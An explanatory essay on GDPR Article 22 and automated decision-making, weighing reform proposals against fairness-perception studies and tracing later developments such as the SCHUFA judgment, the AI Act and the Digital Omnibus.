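The legal proposals concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to the text in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, people have a right not to face a decision that a computer makes entirely on its own if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if:

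- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the safeguards depend on that law.

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit, and a program refuses her because an old record, from a job she has since lost, puts her income over the limit. No official has looked at her application. The refusal has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies. There is no contract, and she hasn't consented, so the authority needs a law that permits the automated decision and protects her interests. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists what that protection should include: human intervention, a chance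 to state her case, an explanation and a way to challenge the refusal. Article 22 would not apply if an official had really made the decision and the program had only advised.

Helberger and her colleagues raise three ideas, as questions for lawmakers and researchers, that would change the benefits applicant's position. One is to widen the grounds for objecting to automated decision-making (ADM). They consider the existing right too narrow because, they say, it covers only fully automated decisions with a legal effect. (In fact it also covers those with similarly significant effects.) They ask whether people should be able to object because a decision offends their dignity, because they don't trust the system to reach a balanced decision, or because they have moral objections to ADM itself. The applicant could then insist on a human decision even if the law permits the program and the program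 uses the correct figure for her income. A ban on ADM for benefits would go further, since the authority couldn't rely on any of the exceptions to the existing right.

Stronger rights to human intervention and challenge would do more to help the applicant correct the mistake in her income record. Helberger and her colleagues complain that national regulators had given little detail about what these rights require, and they want research into whether the rights make people see decisions as more just. An official who merely confirms what is on the screen would leave the old income record in place. The applicant needs someone with the time to check it and the power to overturn the refusal.

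The authors also want people to have more room to disagree with automated decisions. People make mistakes and change their minds, which is one reason legal procedures allow appeals. The authors suggest treating algorithmic fairness as a process that leaves room for error and competing arguments, but they don't explain how this would work. In the benefit case, it might mean that the refusal takes effect only after the applicant has had time to respond, or that an official can make an exception for someone whose income is slightly over the limit.

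### What the survey can support

The researchers asked respondents who would make a fairer decision, but not whose decision they would accept. They needed to ask both to show that people can find AI fairer and still reject its decisions. Their only evidence for this is remarks that some respondents happened to make.

Very few respondents made such remarks. Among the 585 people who took a side, only about eight chose AI and also mentioned the need for a human touch. According to a footnote in the article, the few who rejected ADM on principle almost always chose humans as fairer, so most of them don't show a gap between fairness and acceptance. Respondents mentioned emotion far more often, but mainly as a reason to call AI fairer, which hardly suggests that people demand empathy from a decision-maker. Nobody asked respondents about these reasons directly, though, so the low numbers can't refute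 the claim either.

Another problem is that respondents in the scenario experiment rated AI best for decisions with serious consequences, which are the decisions Article 22 is reserved for. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, report that people judged AI fairer when the consequences were severe, and illustrate the result with a parking fine and a prosecutor's decision to bring criminal charges. If lawmakers relied on these ratings alone, they would have less reason to restrict ADM for criminal charges than for parking fines.

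The proposals don't necessarily depend on such numbers. A right to challenge a decision protects people whose cases the program gets wrong, even if most others are content with it. A right to object on moral grounds could be worth having even if only one person in a hundred used it. But the argument for it would then rest on a view about dignity, and the survey would add little more than examples.

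### Choosing a human who seems less impartial

Later experiments provide better evidence that people can judge AI favourably and still not choose it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager decides and one where an AI program does. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet about 77% wanted the human to decide.

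This is close to the gap that Helberger and her colleagues describe, although impartiality is only one part of fairness. Their explanation fits less well, because participants thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Lawmakers have little reason to protect an applicant's hope of charming the decision-maker, which is different from asking for dignity or a fair hearing.

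In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial AI program and a biased human for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it went against them. When they didn't know the direction of the bias, 63% chose the AI. However, the researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to get the job or loan, which invites them to think about their own advantage.

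In a third experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 318 people that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. Of those told they were respected, 19% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41% of those told they were looked down on. Most people still wanted a human even when they had reason to expect prejudice, so the preference for a human reversed in only one of the two experiments on bias.

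These results support a right to object more than a ban. With a right to object, people could ask for a human to decide, but those who expect officials to be prejudiced could keep the automated decision, which a ban would prevent.

### How much human involvement matters

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested several ways of combining people and programs. Their 1,598 participants, recruited from an online marketplace in the US, read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Each participant saw one of four procedures and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

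| Procedure | All areas | Police | Schools | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program advises, official always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Official decides without a program | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Official usually relies on the program alone | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Program decides, official can't override it | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The fully automated procedure scored lowest, but still above the midpoint of 4, and for police searches it scored as well as a human officer. These findings give weak support for banning ADM and better support for keeping people involved, although the authority saves no work if an official analyses every case.

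Participants considered the fully automated procedure about as accurate as the human one but still rated it less fair. This is the best evidence here that people care about more than correct decisions. The experiment didn't measure dignity, so it doesn't show that dignity is the reason. Officials and programs working together scored high mainly because participants expected this procedure to be more accurate.

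Having an official examine only some cases raised the score by 0.20 points compared with full automation, and having the official examine every case added another 0.36. This suggests that occasional human intervention achieves less than regular involvement. But the experiment is only loosely comparable to Article 22, because the official chose which cases to examine, whereas under Article 22 the benefit applicant would request a review of her own case.

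Giving reasons for a decision can also make ADM more acceptable. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official decision letters about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. People rated human decisions as fairer overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, but about 0.2 points when it gave reasons specific to the case. One such reason, in the daycare letter, was that none of the centres the mother had chosen had a free place.

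Participants also rated separately whether the decision was fair and whether the authority had treated the applicant appropriately. The two ratings correlated at 0.88, so people hardly distinguished between them. This is a problem for an argument that separates fair decisions from proper treatment, though the answers may be similar partly because people gave both after reading the same letter. On the wish for a hearing, Henning and Langenbach cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which hearing rights made automated decisions seem fairer.

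### The law since 2020

The CJEU had not yet interpreted Article 22 when Helberger and her colleagues wrote their article. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the court's first opportunity was *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and pointed out that its clients made the decisions. The German court saw a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain itself if only the lender had made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated.

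The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023. According to its press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), calculating the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give the score a "determining role" in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, but the German court still had to check whether national law contained a valid exception.

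The judgment partly addresses the complaint that Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, because an organisation can't always avoid the rule by leaving the last step to somebody else. It also makes the term "right to object" somewhat misleading, because if the GDPR prohibits a decision in principle, the prohibition applies whether or not the person objects.

Regulators have also begun to explain what human intervention requires. The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance in July 2025 after a public consultation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). According to PPC Land (2026), the consultation drew attention to automation bias, the tendency of human reviewers to defer to a program's output. Because of this bias, an official reviewing the benefit applicant's case might simply approve the refusal again.

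The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. People affected by certain decisions can request an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in Article 86 of the final Act; Henning and Langenbach quote it from a draft, where it was Article 68c. It isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so the applicant could use it even if an official had decided with the help of AI. However, a program that only applies rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The right to an explanation also doesn't let her refuse an AI-assisted decision on grounds of dignity or conscience.

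The AI Act's high-risk obligations, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them, as the law firm Steptoe reports. The EU separated the changes to the Act from a wider reform of data law to extend the deadlines in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A provisional agreement doesn't change the dates in the Act until it is formally adopted.

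The wider reform, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too. On 20 February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) offered national governments a revised version to discuss, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) finds appears to drop the change to Article 22. Unless the EU adopts an amendment, the existing rule remains in force. The dispute is about whether to loosen Article 22 or leave it alone, and neither would give people the wider grounds to object that Helberger and her colleagues had in mind.

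### Rights that people don't know about

A right to human intervention helps only people who know they can use it. In Invior's 2025 survey for the Dutch data protection authority, 37% of respondents didn't know this right existed, PPC Land reports. Only 11% didn't know they can ask what an organisation does with their data. The authority published the results on 21 April 2026.

Respondents probably know less about their rights than these figures suggest, because they saw a list of rights and could guess. The list included an invented right, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed they had it. It resembles the right to refuse ADM on moral grounds, which Helberger and her colleagues want lawmakers to consider.

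About 19% of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. These decisions weren't necessarily automated. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority and 39% made no complaint. Of those who made no complaint, 31% didn't know they could.

People may also not realise that a computer was involved. The survey described someone who had waited years for social housing and was never invited to a viewing, although others in the same position were. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a probable cause. The story came from a real case in which software miscalculated a man's income and excluded him from viewings. He discovered the error by requesting his data.
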